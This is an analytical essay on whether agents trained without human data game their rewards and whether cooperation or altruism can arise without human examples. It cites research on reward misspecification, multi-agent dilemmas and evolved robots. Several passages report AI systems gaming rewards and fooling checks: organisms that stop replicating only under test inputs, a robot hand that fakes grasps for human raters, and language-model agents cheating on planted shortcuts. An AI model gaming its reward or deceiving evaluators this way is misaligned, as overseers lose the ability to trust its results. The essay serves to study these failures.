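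The third case looks much more like deliberate deception. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves, from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system tested the mutant in isolation and eliminated it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise. The test always supplied the same inputs, and organisms had evolved that stopped replicating when they received those inputs but replicated quickly everywhere else. When Ofria varied the inputs, organisms evolved that performed the tasks that sped them up only some of the time, at random, which gave them a chance of passing the test. He finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent.

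None of these organisms needed any concept of a test or of Ofria. A mutant that happened to stop replicating on the test inputs survived, while a fast mutant that kept replicating was deleted. Over many generations, this selection alone produced behavior that a person would show only by planning to deceive.

Agents without human data sometimes resemble living things, which counts against the idea that they must turn out alien. In the simulations with opposing muscles, some creatures crawled like inchworms, while others galloped like horses on long limbs supported by stiff, bone-like material. In 1990 the biologist Tom Ray ran Tierra, a simulated world in which self-copying programs competed. It soon contained parasites, programs immune to them, and parasites that preyed on other parasites. It also contained cooperators, and cheats that took advantage of them. Ray had specified no fitness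 function, so these programs had no stated goal to game. However, the resemblance is in bodies and strategies, and an agent can be lifelike in these ways without having humane aims.

### When winning is the whole purpose

AlphaZero's reward for winning matched what its designers wanted, so they could welcome any unexpected way to win. Krakovna and colleagues say the same of Move 37, the AlphaGo move that astonished Go experts and helped the program win its second game against Lee Sedol. They contrast it with a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block upside down. Both solutions were surprising, and one counts as a brilliant move and the other as a cheat only because of what people wanted.

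An agent rewarded for winning can still win in ways its designers didn't intend. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. Lehman and colleagues report that one evolved player won many games by immediately making a move extremely far away. The opposing programs expanded their representation of the board to include the move, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. AlphaZero couldn't win this way because it could choose only legal moves on a fixed board and played against itself.

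AlphaZero's designers could also reward the real objective, winning, because the program could learn from it from the start. Even when two beginners move at random, one of them sometimes wins. Many other tasks don't provide this early feedback. In NetHack, a computer game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return, success is so rare that an agent rewarded only for succeeding has nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore usually reward the game's score, which rises when a player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper. Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters. A general agent would face many goals that are hard to reach or measure, such as making a scientific breakthrough, so its designers would probably need proxies too. AlphaZero shows that an agent can learn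 without human data and without gaming its reward, but it may be difficult to give agents such a clear objective outside board games.

Human examples can help when the reward misstates the goal. OpenAI suggested that a learner copying people would have finished the CoastRunners race, because nearly all human players try to. The company also suggested two remedies that need no examples to copy. One was to give the agent a little human feedback on its behaviour. The other was to partly replace human data with broader experience, by training the agent on many similar games from which it might infer that the goal of a race is to finish.

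Agents can also game human feedback. In one experiment, people watched video clips of a simulated robot hand and judged whether it was grasping an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to grasp it. Learning from human text does not remove the problem. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, saw GPT-5-mini step back and forth between two squares of a simplified boat race to collect points, and *BAITBENCH* (2026) found that language-model agents cheated at rates between 21 and 76 per cent on tasks with planted shortcuts. Gaming therefore depends on the gap between the reward and its purpose, and on whether the agent can find and exploit that gap. Human data can narrow the gap, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient to close it.

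### How often it happens

We can't tell from the well-known collections how common gaming is. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 examples by 2020. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 from 90 submissions and described the result as a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues published 26 more in 2026. To calculate a rate, we would also need to know how many agents did what their designers wanted, and people don't submit those cases.

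Published reports can also understate how common gaming is. Lehman and colleagues note that researchers usually fix a faulty reward, run the experiment again and publish only the final version. Many cases must therefore have gone unreported, and others may have gone unnoticed because the score looked fine. Their collection of anecdotes proves that gaming happens in many kinds of system, but it can't establish how often. They suggested surveying researchers to find out how often evolution surprises them.

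Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, made a more systematic count. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The researchers built small artificial worlds, such as grids, and drew two reward functions at random for each, R₀ and R₁. They treated R₀ as the true reward and mixed the two to make a series of proxies:

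R_t = (1 − t)R₀ + tR₁

Researchers tested proxy rewards ranging from almost correct to unrelated to the true reward, and tracked the true reward as they optimised each proxy harder. In 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose at first and later fell. This shows that gaming doesn't require a complicated game or a software bug. But the figure doesn't measure how often a carefully designed reward would fail badly, because engineers don't choose rewards at random and the count includes any fall, however small.

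*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) gives a more recent estimate for agents trained on standard video games, simulated robots and simpler tasks. It reports that experts found reward hacking in 21.3 per cent of 2,156 training episodes, including 28.7 per cent of those in Atari games and 16.2 per cent of those in simulated robot control. In a separate experiment with 600 runs, bringing the reward closer to the true objective reduced hacking more than either of the other changes tested.

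We would expect that last result if gaming depends on the gap between a reward and its purpose, though it is partly true by definition, since a reward that matches its purpose leaves little to hack. The overall rate is much less reliable. Three of the 15 environments were designed to provoke hacking, and the study's categories are broad enough to include a navigation agent that takes an inefficient route. At one point the paper describes the same 2,156 episodes as non-hacking. Shihab and colleagues labelled about 13,000 further episodes with their own detectors, which they acknowledge is circular.

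The two figures near 20 per cent are not comparable, because one is a share of combinations of randomly drawn rewards and the other is a share of episodes, many of which may come from the same agent. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) says that benchmarks for reward hacking are scarce and that the behaviour is difficult to measure reliably. For agents trained without human data, there is still no good estimate of how often a reward that competent people wrote in earnest leads to gaming.

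### Gaming without an aim

An agent games its reward when it scores well on the proxy and badly on what its designers wanted. We can establish this by comparing the two scores, without taking a view about what was going on inside the agent. People often infer that the agent had an alien aim, and sometimes that it had no aim at all. These are explanations of the agent's behaviour, and they can't both be true of the same agent.

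*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* separates reward hacking from goal misgeneralisation, where an agent pursues a different goal from the one its training encoded. Under the definition it cites from Di Langosco and colleagues, a claim of goal misgeneralisation requires showing that a goal-directed policy explains the agent's behaviour better than a policy with no goal. This usually means changing the situation. For example, an agent may have learned to collect a coin that always lay at the end of a level. If someone moves the coin and the agent still heads for the end, it seems to have learned the wrong goal, even though its original reward was correct.

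A similar test would help explain the CoastRunners boat's behaviour. If the researchers had moved the three targets to another part of the course and the boat had sought them out, it would have behaved as if its aim were to hit targets. If it had kept circling in the empty lagoon, it would have had a routine and not much of an aim. Its original behaviour fits both explanations equally well.

Sims's creatures are easier to judge, because a tall, rigid body that topples over at the start has no more of an aim than a falling tree. The program that deleted GenProg's files didn't need to represent them as an obstacle to a high score, because selection would have kept it whatever the reason for the deletion. Calling these agents ruthless would confuse them with the process that selected them. That process selected only on the score, which doesn't show that the agents wanted anything.

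The hide-and-seek agents are better candidates for having aims, since they chased, blocked and hid from opponents whose behaviour kept changing. But their skills were closely tied to the game. They could move boxes precisely enough to build a shelter, yet when OpenAI gave them other tasks with the same kinds of objects, their earlier training did not drastically improve their performance or learning speed.

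Byrnes's argument concerns agents that pursue an outcome and choose whatever means will achieve it. The classic cases show that training can favour unwanted means, but most don't show whether the agent was pursuing anything. They also provide little evidence of how an agent would treat people whose wishes it understood. The agent steering the boat had no information about what OpenAI wanted, so it could not have respected or disregarded those wishes.

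## Whether more capable agents behave better or worse without human data

If capability alone improved values, stronger agents should behave better than weaker ones trained on the same task with the same reward. We can't tell from a single agent that games its reward whether greater skill made its behaviour better or worse. A few groups have compared stronger and weaker agents that had no human examples to copy, and the stronger agents behaved better in some comparisons and worse in others.

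### Nine misstated rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the most direct test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, training reinforcement learners in four simulated environments. In a traffic simulator, the agent sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In a simulated COVID-19 epidemic, modelled on Austin, Texas, it decides each day whether to tighten, relax or maintain social-distancing rules. In a medical simulator, it chooses an insulin dose every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies. The simulators contain facts about people, such as how drivers brake when they get too close to the car in front, but the agents learned by trial and error.

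Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxy rewards, each different from the true reward in a known way. They trained agents of different sizes on each proxy, then scored them by the true reward as well.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | too small a penalty for acceleration | no fall |
| Traffic | too small a penalty for changing lanes | abrupt fall |
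| Traffic | average speed in place of commute time | abrupt fall |
| Traffic | speed measured only near a merge | abrupt fall |
| COVID-19 | too small a penalty for harm to health | no fall |
| COVID-19 | political cost left out | abrupt fall |
| Riverraid | too little weight on smooth movement | no fall |
| Riverraid | penalty for shooting added | no fall |
| Insulin | health risk in place of cost to the patient | gradual fall |

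The largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment. True reward fell with size in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it dropped sharply at the size where the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition, after sudden changes in physics such as freezing.

The type of flaw in the proxy may matter, though nine cases are too few to establish a rule. True reward fell in only one of the four cases where the proxy measured the right things but weighted them wrongly. It fell in three of the four cases where the proxy measured something else, and in the only case where the proxy covered too small an area.

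Size is an imperfect measure of capability, so Pan and colleagues also tried three others. In Riverraid, they trained an agent for longer on the proxy that underweighted smooth movement. True reward rose at first and then fell, although enlarging the network hadn't lowered it on a proxy with the same flaw. In the traffic simulator, they let the agent control acceleration more precisely, and true reward fell while the proxy stayed about the same. In the epidemic simulator, they gave the agent better information by testing more of the population, and true reward fell slightly. So the effect on true reward can depend on which capability improves.

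The experiment by Pan and colleagues shows that greater capability doesn't reliably correct a bad reward, and can increase the harm it does. But five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often greater capability makes things worse. Pan and colleagues designed the proxies to be wrong so they could study what happens when a reward is wrong.

"Worse" also means worse by the true reward that the researchers chose, which isn't always morally worse. In the epidemic, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It lost true reward because strict rules are unpopular when few people seem to be ill, but some health ministers would prefer its policy. The larger insulin agent reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but its extra insulin was expected to cost the patient more than it saved, and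 a richer patient might gladly pay the difference. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 units.

### The highway merge

In the highway task, the agent controlled some of the cars waiting on a slip road to join the main traffic. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small networks merged their cars, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger networks kept their cars stopped on the slip road so that nobody on the highway had to brake. This raised the average speed but lengthened the average commute, because the people in the stopped cars were stuck.

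Some made-up numbers show how both averages can rise. Suppose that 20 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it keeps waiting while the others drive at 30 metres per second, the mean speed is

(20 × 30 + 0) / 21 ≈ 28.6 m/s

If it merges and all 21 cars drive at 27 m/s, the mean speed is 27 m/s. An agent rewarded for speed will therefore leave the car where it is. Now take the time that each car needs to cover one kilometre, and count 600 seconds for the car that is stuck:

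(20 × 33.3 + 600) / 21 ≈ 60 s

If the car merges, every car takes about 37 seconds (1,000/27). Leaving it on the slip road raises the mean speed by 6 per cent and the mean travel time by 63 per cent. The two measures give opposite results because a stopped car can lower the mean speed only by its own share, 27/21 or about 1.3 m/s, however long it waits, while its travel time can grow without limit.

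*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) found that higher average speeds went with shorter commutes in a traffic simulation where cars followed a standard model of human driving. Once an agent learned to maximise speed, the correlation broke down, and the agent earned less true reward than the humanlike drivers. Like the CoastRunners score, average speed was a good guide only while drivers behaved as people usually do. When Laidlaw and colleagues penalised the agent for reaching situations that the humanlike drivers rarely reached, it outperformed them on the true reward too.

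Karwowski and colleagues give a geometric explanation for why an agent would improve at first and get worse later. An untrained agent does most things badly, so it can raise the proxy by improving in several ways at once, and if the proxy is at all reasonable, some of this improvement also raises the true reward. Eventually the agent reaches the limits of what is possible, and from then on it can raise the proxy only by doing worse at some things to do better at others.

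Suppose a student has three hours to prepare for an exam. Understanding a topic takes two hours and memorising one takes an hour, but either earns one mark. The student can get two marks by understanding one topic and memorising another, but can only get three by memorising three topics. As the mark (the proxy) rises from 0 to 2 to 3, the number of topics the student understands (the true reward) goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0. Karwowski and colleagues show that such reversals become more likely as optimisation continues, and less likely the closer the proxy is to the true reward.

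This makes it risky to predict a strong agent's behaviour from that of weaker ones. Someone who tested only the smaller traffic networks would have seen cars merging normally. Pan and colleagues tried to detect the change automatically by comparing each new policy with a smaller one that people had already judged acceptable. They measured how often each of several detectors gave a randomly chosen bad policy a higher warning score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, and every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one of the five tasks.

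### When skill serves both rewards

Riverraid provides a counter-example. Pan and colleagues rewarded some agents for staying alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, which they called a "pacifist run", and used the ordinary game score as the true reward. Although players score points by destroying enemies, larger networks did better on both measures because they steered better, survived much longer and collected points for passing checkpoints. Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level while the game continued, which earned a high pacifist reward but kept them from passing any checkpoints.

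Greater capability can therefore go with better results without any human data, even when the reward is misstated. Flying well happened to raise both the proxy and the true reward, while the equivalent skill on the highway raised only the proxy.

Both outcomes fit a simple model. Pan and colleagues treat an agent's optimisation power as the range of policies that its training can effectively search. Suppose that every policy π requires some level of capability, k(π), and that training finds the policy with the highest proxy reward among those an agent of capability c can reach:

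π_c = argmax J(π, R̂), over all π with k(π) ≤ c

As c increases, the agent can use new policies and keeps all the old ones, so its proxy reward can only rise or stay the same. The formula doesn't determine what happens to the true reward, which falls if the agent switches to stranding cars on a slip road and rises if it switches to a better way of dodging obstacles. To predict the effect of more capability, we would need to know which policies are hard to learn and how they affect everyone else.

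### Larger networks in two games

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, by Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), shows the same dependence in games where agents can help or harm each other. In Gathering, two players collect apples, which regrow, for one point each. A player can also fire a beam, and hitting the other player twice removes them temporarily. This earns no points, but it leaves all the apples to the attacker. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, every wolf close enough to the capture gets a reward, which is larger if both are there.

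Leibo and colleagues measured how often agents fired the beam in Gathering and how often they hunted alone in Wolfpack. They called both kinds of behaviour defection. Then they changed the agents in three ways that might each count as an improvement:

| Change to the agent | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| larger network | more attacks | less lone hunting |
| more weight on future rewards | more attacks | more lone hunting |
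| larger store of past experience to learn from | fewer attacks | less lone hunting |

Larger networks behaved worse in Gathering and better in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by how hard each policy is to learn. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples peacefully while almost ignoring the other player, but to attack, it must track and aim at a moving target. In Wolfpack, a wolf can hunt alone while ignoring its partner, but hunting together requires coordination. In each game, the larger network was better able to learn the harder policy, which was harmful in Gathering and cooperative in Wolfpack.

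Leibo and colleagues matched cooperative and defecting agents against each other and recorded their average scores. Both games could produce the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so a theorist who saw only those scores would have expected similar behaviour in both.

Far-sightedness can make agents more aggressive, which complicates the strategic argument that agents who care about the future have more reason to cooperate. In Gathering, an attacker gives up time now to have the apples to itself later, and agents that weighed the future more heavily attacked more readily. However, they didn't learn to attack when apples grew back faster than one player could collect them, because they then had no reason to.

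The experiment compared only two network sizes, so it can't show what would happen with much larger ones. Researchers can also test the explanation by making cooperation harder to learn while keeping the agents and payoffs the same. Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) did something close to this in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*. Their two agents moved around a five-by-five grid and could catch a stag together for 25 points each or eat a plant for 2. An agent that met the stag alone lost a point.

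Hunting should have been an easy choice. If p is the chance that the other agent also hunts, then hunting pays more on average than foraging when

25p − (1 − p) > 2

which is true once p exceeds about 12 per cent. When the stag always moved towards the nearest agent, the pairs learned strategies that included hunting together. When it moved at random, they settled almost entirely for plants in three of the four versions of the game. The payoffs were the same throughout. The agents ended up with the worse outcome because the better one had become harder to reach, as Leibo and colleagues' explanation would lead us to expect. In a task like this, more capable agents would probably cooperate more.

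Evolved agents show a similar split. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, bred populations of 50 small neural networks for 50,000 generations, using the number of neurons as a rough measure of intelligence. The networks played one of two games repeatedly, and each neuron carried a small fitness penalty. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations with more neurons cooperated less on average (a rank correlation of −0.23). In the snowdrift game, where both players share the benefits of cooperation and a player does better by cooperating with a cheat than by cheating too, the correlation was positive but negligible (0.009).

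In both games, cooperation also varied more and peaked at higher levels in populations with more neurons. Networks with memory could cooperate selectively with partners that cooperated back, which allowed cooperation to spread. Once it was common, simple networks that always cooperated could spread too, and cheats could then exploit them. Intelligence made these cycles of rising and falling cooperation larger. The researchers didn't set the number of neurons, and cooperation also affected which networks survived, so the correlations don't isolate the effect of intelligence on cooperation.

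### Learning to read a partner

More recent work looks at a specific ability instead of network size. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents to play the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds at a time. Each agent's network read the whole history of the match, much as a language model reads a text, but none of its training data came from people. Half of its matches were against another learning agent, and half were against randomly drawn players with simple, fixed strategies. The agent had to work out which kind of opponent it faced from the opponent's moves alone.

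Agents trained in this way learned to cooperate with each other. Agents that met only other learners ended up cheating every time. Agents that were told at the start who their opponent was did the same, which is surprising because they had strictly more information.

Weis and colleagues traced the process in three steps. First, an agent that faced a variety of opponents learned to recognise a strategy during the match and adapt to it, which made the agent exploitable. The researchers then froze such an agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which meant steering the other into cooperating on unfair terms and taking the larger share of the points. Finally, they paired two extortionists. Each pushed the other towards cooperating, and further training made both more cooperative.

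This supports part of the strategic argument, since being able to understand and influence a partner led selfish agents to cooperate. But they cooperated because each could pressure the other, and agents that knew who they were facing did not need to develop the ability that made them vulnerable to that pressure. An agent that could extort its partner without being vulnerable to extortion itself would presumably keep taking the larger share.

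### What sets the sign

Changing the reward can matter far more than the differences so far. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, trained agents with the same learning algorithm but let them share their rewards to different degrees. If r_i is what agent i earns by itself and n is the number of agents, then agent i learns from

U_i = s r_i + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × Σ r_j

where the sum covers the other agents and s is the proportion of its own reward that each agent keeps. In a game called Clean Up, agents earn points by picking apples, but apples grow only if somebody keeps a nearby river clean. Agents that kept all their own rewards had an average return of 0. Agents that shared everything equally reached 970. The best result, 1,780, came when another agent's reward counted half as much as an agent's own. Guo and colleagues suggest that full sharing makes it hard for an agent to tell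 which of its actions helped, and lets some agents do nothing while others work.

An engineer who changed s could therefore turn a group that failed completely into one that kept the river clean. The study didn't vary capability, but its results suggest that better learners would probably find better ways to help if they had a share in each other's success, and might only compete more effectively for the apples if they didn't.

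Whether agents trained without human data behave better or worse as they become more capable therefore depends on the reward and the environment. This rules out both the simplest version of the claim that capability improves values, which is that any learner behaves better as it becomes more capable, and the opposite claim that capability without human data always makes behaviour worse. More capable models don't always behave better when trained on human data either. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, cooperated less than other models from the same companies.

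We can't determine whether more capable agents more often behave better or worse by counting these results, because Pan and colleagues chose rewards that were wrong, and Leibo and colleagues chose games in which selfish and shared interests conflict.

Without human data, the slope b, or the improvement in conduct for each unit of capability, varies from case to case. It is negative on the highway and in Gathering, and positive in the pacifist run and in Wolfpack. This is a problem for the comparison with language models, because human data could seem to have a large effect or none, depending on which case we compare them with.

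The results don't test Müller and Cannon's argument, because none of these agents can evaluate whether its goal is worth pursuing. Byrnes could accept all of these findings, even the encouraging ones. The wolves learned to hunt together because a joint capture earned more reward, and he expects a ruthless agent to cooperate as long as cooperating earns it more.

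## Whether concern for others can arise without human data

Hunting together benefited each of the wolves, but people also help others even when doing so harms themselves. If this behavior had to come from human examples, agents trained without any should never show it. In *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, Floreano and Keller (2010) follow biologists in distinguishing cooperation, which increases the fitness (reproductive success) of both the helper and the recipient, from altruism, which reduces the helper's own fitness.

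### When altruism spreads

The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 when natural selection favours altruism. Suppose a gene makes animals help each other, and each act of help costs the helper c offspring and gives the recipient b extra offspring. The gene loses copies through the helper but gains copies if the recipient carries it too. Their relatedness, r, is 1 if they are clones and 0 if the recipient is no more likely than a random member of the population to share the helper's genes. Full siblings have a relatedness of 0.5 and cousins 0.125. The gene spreads if

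rb > c

If the benefit b is 5 (unrelated to the slope b in earlier sections) and the cost c is 1, then at a relatedness of 0.25 the expected gain is 0.25 × 5 = 1.25. This is more than the cost, so helping spreads. At a relatedness of 0.1, the gain is only 0.5, so helping dies out. The rule has no term for intelligence, or for what the helper knows or feels.

Biologists can rarely test Hamilton's rule with exact numbers, because they can't measure how much an act of help lowers an ant's fitness or raises its sister's. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, avoided this problem by evolving simulated robots and setting both amounts themselves. Groups of eight small wheeled robots searched an arena for eight food items and pushed them to a white wall. Each robot had six sensors and a neural network with 33 adjustable connections.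 Two of the network's outputs drove the wheels, and the third determined whether the robot kept or shared the reward for an item it delivered. Keeping the reward raised the robot's own fitness by c, while sharing it gave the robot nothing and split b equally among the other seven.

The researchers controlled relatedness by putting copies of the same robot in a group. Eight clones gave a relatedness of 1. For 0.25, they used three copies of one robot, three of a second and two of a third, so 14 of the 56 ways to pick a robot and then a groupmate gave two clones. They tested five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, and ran each of the 25 combinations 20 times. Every run had 200 groups and lasted 500 generations. Each robot's chance of reproducing was proportional to its fitness. The first generation had random connections and shared about half the food it delivered.

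We can check the rule by hand in the mixed group. Let c = 1 and b = 4, so that each of the other seven robots gets 4/7 of a point from a shared item. Six of the eight robots have two clones in the group, which together get 1.14 points. The other two robots have one clone each, which gets 0.57. On average, sharing brings a robot's clones

(6 × 1.14 + 2 × 0.57) / 8 ≈ 1 point

which is exactly what the robot gives up. Selection should then push neither way. In the populations at this break-even point, the average level of sharing stayed close to one half, with some populations drifting up and others down. Whenever r was greater than c/b, nearly all the robots' food ended up shared, and whenever it was smaller, sharing almost disappeared. Mutations kept it from quite reaching either extreme.

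This match is impressive because the robots violated several assumptions behind the rule. Theorists usually assume that each mutation has a small effect, but in one condition that Waibel and colleagues examined, 40 per cent of test mutations changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter. A gene's effect also often depended on other genes. The researchers did keep one simplifying assumption, that costs and benefits add up, which is often false in nature.

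The robots became much better foragers over the generations, while sharing rose in some populations and fell in others. Whether they became generous therefore depended on relatedness and payoffs rather than on skill. The researchers chose both and built in the option to share, so human influence was considerable, but the robots had no human example to copy.

Sharing took only a single output, so these robots never had to work out how to help. Floreano and Keller describe a separate experiment in which altruism required teamwork. Ten robots could push small tokens alone or large tokens together. A small token earned one point for the robot that pushed it, while a large token earned one point for every robot in the group. Two robots could therefore produce ten points by moving a large token, compared with two points if each pushed a small one. But large tokens were harder to move and earned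 the pushers no more. Unrelated robots specialised in small tokens, while clones mainly pushed large ones. Related robots also evolved to signal where food was, although this attracted competitors. Unrelated robots never did so when selection acted on individuals.

### Why reciprocity is harder to evolve

People help strangers as well as relatives. According to the strategic argument, unrelated agents should come to help each other if they meet repeatedly and can stop helping partners who give nothing back. André and Nolfi (2016), in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, gave simulated robots an easy opportunity to evolve this behavior, but it did not evolve.

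Two robots foraged in an arena one metre square and stayed partners throughout a trial. Occasionally one got stuck and turned from green to blue. André and Nolfi set the rates so that a stuck robot took 2,000 time steps on average to free itself, or 400 if its partner came within a centimetre and waited there. Ignoring travel time, the helper lost about 400 steps of foraging and saved its partner about 1,600. By Hamilton's rule, selection should favour helping if the partners' genetic relatedness, r, is above 0.25.

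André and Nolfi evolved ten populations of 100 robots for 500 generations in each of two conditions. In one condition every robot worked with a clone of itself, and in the other with a random member of the population. They then measured how readily the best robot in each population freed a stuck partner, and repeated the measurement with the partner invisible to find out how often a robot would help by accident.

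| Partner during evolution | Helping rate | Helping rate with partner invisible |
|---|---|---|
| clone | 0.151 | 0.039 |
| unrelated robot | 0.006 | 0.042 |

Robots that had evolved with clones typically foraged until they saw a stuck partner, then stopped to free it. Robots that had evolved with strangers helped less than they would have by chance, so they were actively keeping away. Getting close was risky because robots that bump into each other often have trouble separating.

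These robots had no memory, so they couldn't return favours. André and Nolfi therefore added an input that recorded how often a robot's partner had helped it, and evolved ten more populations of unrelated robots for 2,000 generations. Helping stayed rare, and it did not depend on how the partner had behaved.

The robots were capable of reciprocity and would have benefited from it. The researchers bred an efficient reciprocator in 1,500 generations by directly rewarding robots for helping only helpful partners. When they added about one of these to each generation of an ordinary population, reciprocity persisted in all 15 runs. It never evolved unaided because the intermediate steps put robots at a disadvantage. Even the bred reciprocator most similar to a selfish robot differed from it at 15 points in its network, and robots with only some of those changes did badly. A few focused so much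 on their partners that they neglected to eat. Selection also couldn't gradually improve a clumsy reciprocator, because returning favours is beneficial only when enough others do it too. Starting with robots that always helped didn't produce reciprocity either, since helping declined before any robot became selective about it.

The strategic argument's calculation for the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows when cooperation benefits an agent that already knows how to retaliate, but it doesn't show that an agent will learn to retaliate during training. Other training methods can still lead selfish agents to cooperate, as Weis and colleagues found. Capability might matter here, because an agent able to think through a whole strategy wouldn't need to find 15 separate changes by chance. Reciprocity has evolved in people and a few other species, and André and Nolfi don't claim that it can never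 evolve.

### What the human case proves

People are much better evidence than any robot that concern for others can arise without human data. Children learn from adults, who learned from earlier adults, but this chain can't go back forever. Far enough back, our ancestors were animals that learned nothing by watching one another. Natural selection and learning from reward led from these animals to people who nurse the sick and feel guilty about lying, without any earlier human record to copy.

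Optimists about AI often appeal to the fact that people care about others. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes debates an imaginary optimist who points out that people and language models are the only minds anyone has met, and that almost none of them are ruthless. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose (2023) imagines an anthropologist observing people 100,000 years ago. The anthropologist would have noticed empathy, parental care and a desire for revenge, and could have predicted that they would last because biological reward systems produce them. If evolution produced a reward system that leads to empathy, perhaps programmers can too.

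Byrnes accepts the facts but rejects the inference, because nobody knows how to write the social instincts that evolution gave people into a reward. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), he estimates that the drives behind compassion amount to hundreds of lines of pseudocode, a rough outline of a program. Pope and Belrose stressed that innate drives are fairly simple, but Byrnes replies that a simple solution doesn't help someone who hasn't found it. He also doesn't think developers can recover the drives from people's ratings of chatbot answers, because those ratings reflect what adults prefer. An adult's sense of humour, for example, is very different from the innate machinery that makes a baby laugh.

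Comparison with other animals supports his emphasis on reward. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, a magazine essay, argues that the learning parts of human and squirrel brains have largely the same structure, but different innate rewards direct them to different things. Squirrels attend to acorns and learn to bury nuts, while people attend to one another and learn social deception. A good learning system can evidently serve either set of interests. Yet Byrnes remarks in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it.

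Byrnes has tried to work out what the human reward function contains. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) describes two drives he considers especially important. Sympathy Reward makes it feel good to think a friend is happy and bad to think the friend is suffering. A powerful AI with only this drive could strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. Approval Reward makes it feel good to be liked and admired, and over time it develops into pride in one's own honesty and respect for what others want. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025) traces much of the dispute between optimists and pessimists to whether future AIs will have anything like Approval Reward.

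His account is a hypothesis, and it also includes two unpleasant drives, to enjoy an enemy's suffering and to pick fights. He proposes that evolution produced these along with the kind ones, so an engineer who somehow repeated the process could get an agent with either or both. We also have very little to generalise from, because people have been able to study only one evolving system, life on Earth, as John Maynard Smith remarked (quoted in Winfield, 2024, *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*). Evolving robots is an attempt to create a second, but Winfield classes the altruism experiments as an abstract model of social animals in general, not of any particular species.

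It is also unclear whether human decency would survive in an agent much more powerful than everyone around it. Byrnes argues both sides. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself being caught and feeling ashamed, but a superintelligence might be certain that nobody could catch it. On the other hand, people also behave well because of how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, whom they can't deceive or brainwash. On the optimistic side, Byrnes also cites Lee Kuan Yew, who stayed "pretty sane and humble" while holding great power for 30 years as Singapore's prime minister. Such cases can't settle the question, since even rulers live among people who could one day turn on them.

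Even if Byrnes is right about all of this, he has conceded that human values arose without human data, so human data can't be necessary for them. He argues that an agent trained by reward won't acquire such values unless somebody gives it the right reward. The human case doesn't refute this, because it shows only that one suitable combination of drives and circumstances exists.

### How far culture makes people imitators

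A defender of the human-data explanation could answer that a person is closer to a language model than to AlphaZero, because everyone alive today had human examples. Children hear millions of words and spend years watching adults. In the passage that Byrnes quotes, Pope and Belrose say that parents provide role models to imitate as well as rewards and punishments, and that most people adopt their culture's values fairly well.

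Byrnes thinks this gives upbringing too much credit. In his view, children imitate because innate drives make them want to. He finds the idea that parents shape children into kind adults almost as absurd as the idea that parents give them four-chambered hearts. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he endorses the view that genes predict much of personality and that parenting, short of abuse or neglect, makes little difference to it. He also thinks people learn their goals during their lives, from reward that their genes supply. *Social drives 1* adds that a learned desire lasts only while it matches a real pattern in that reward. A child with no innate reward for kindness might therefore learn to act kindly and then stop caring about it.

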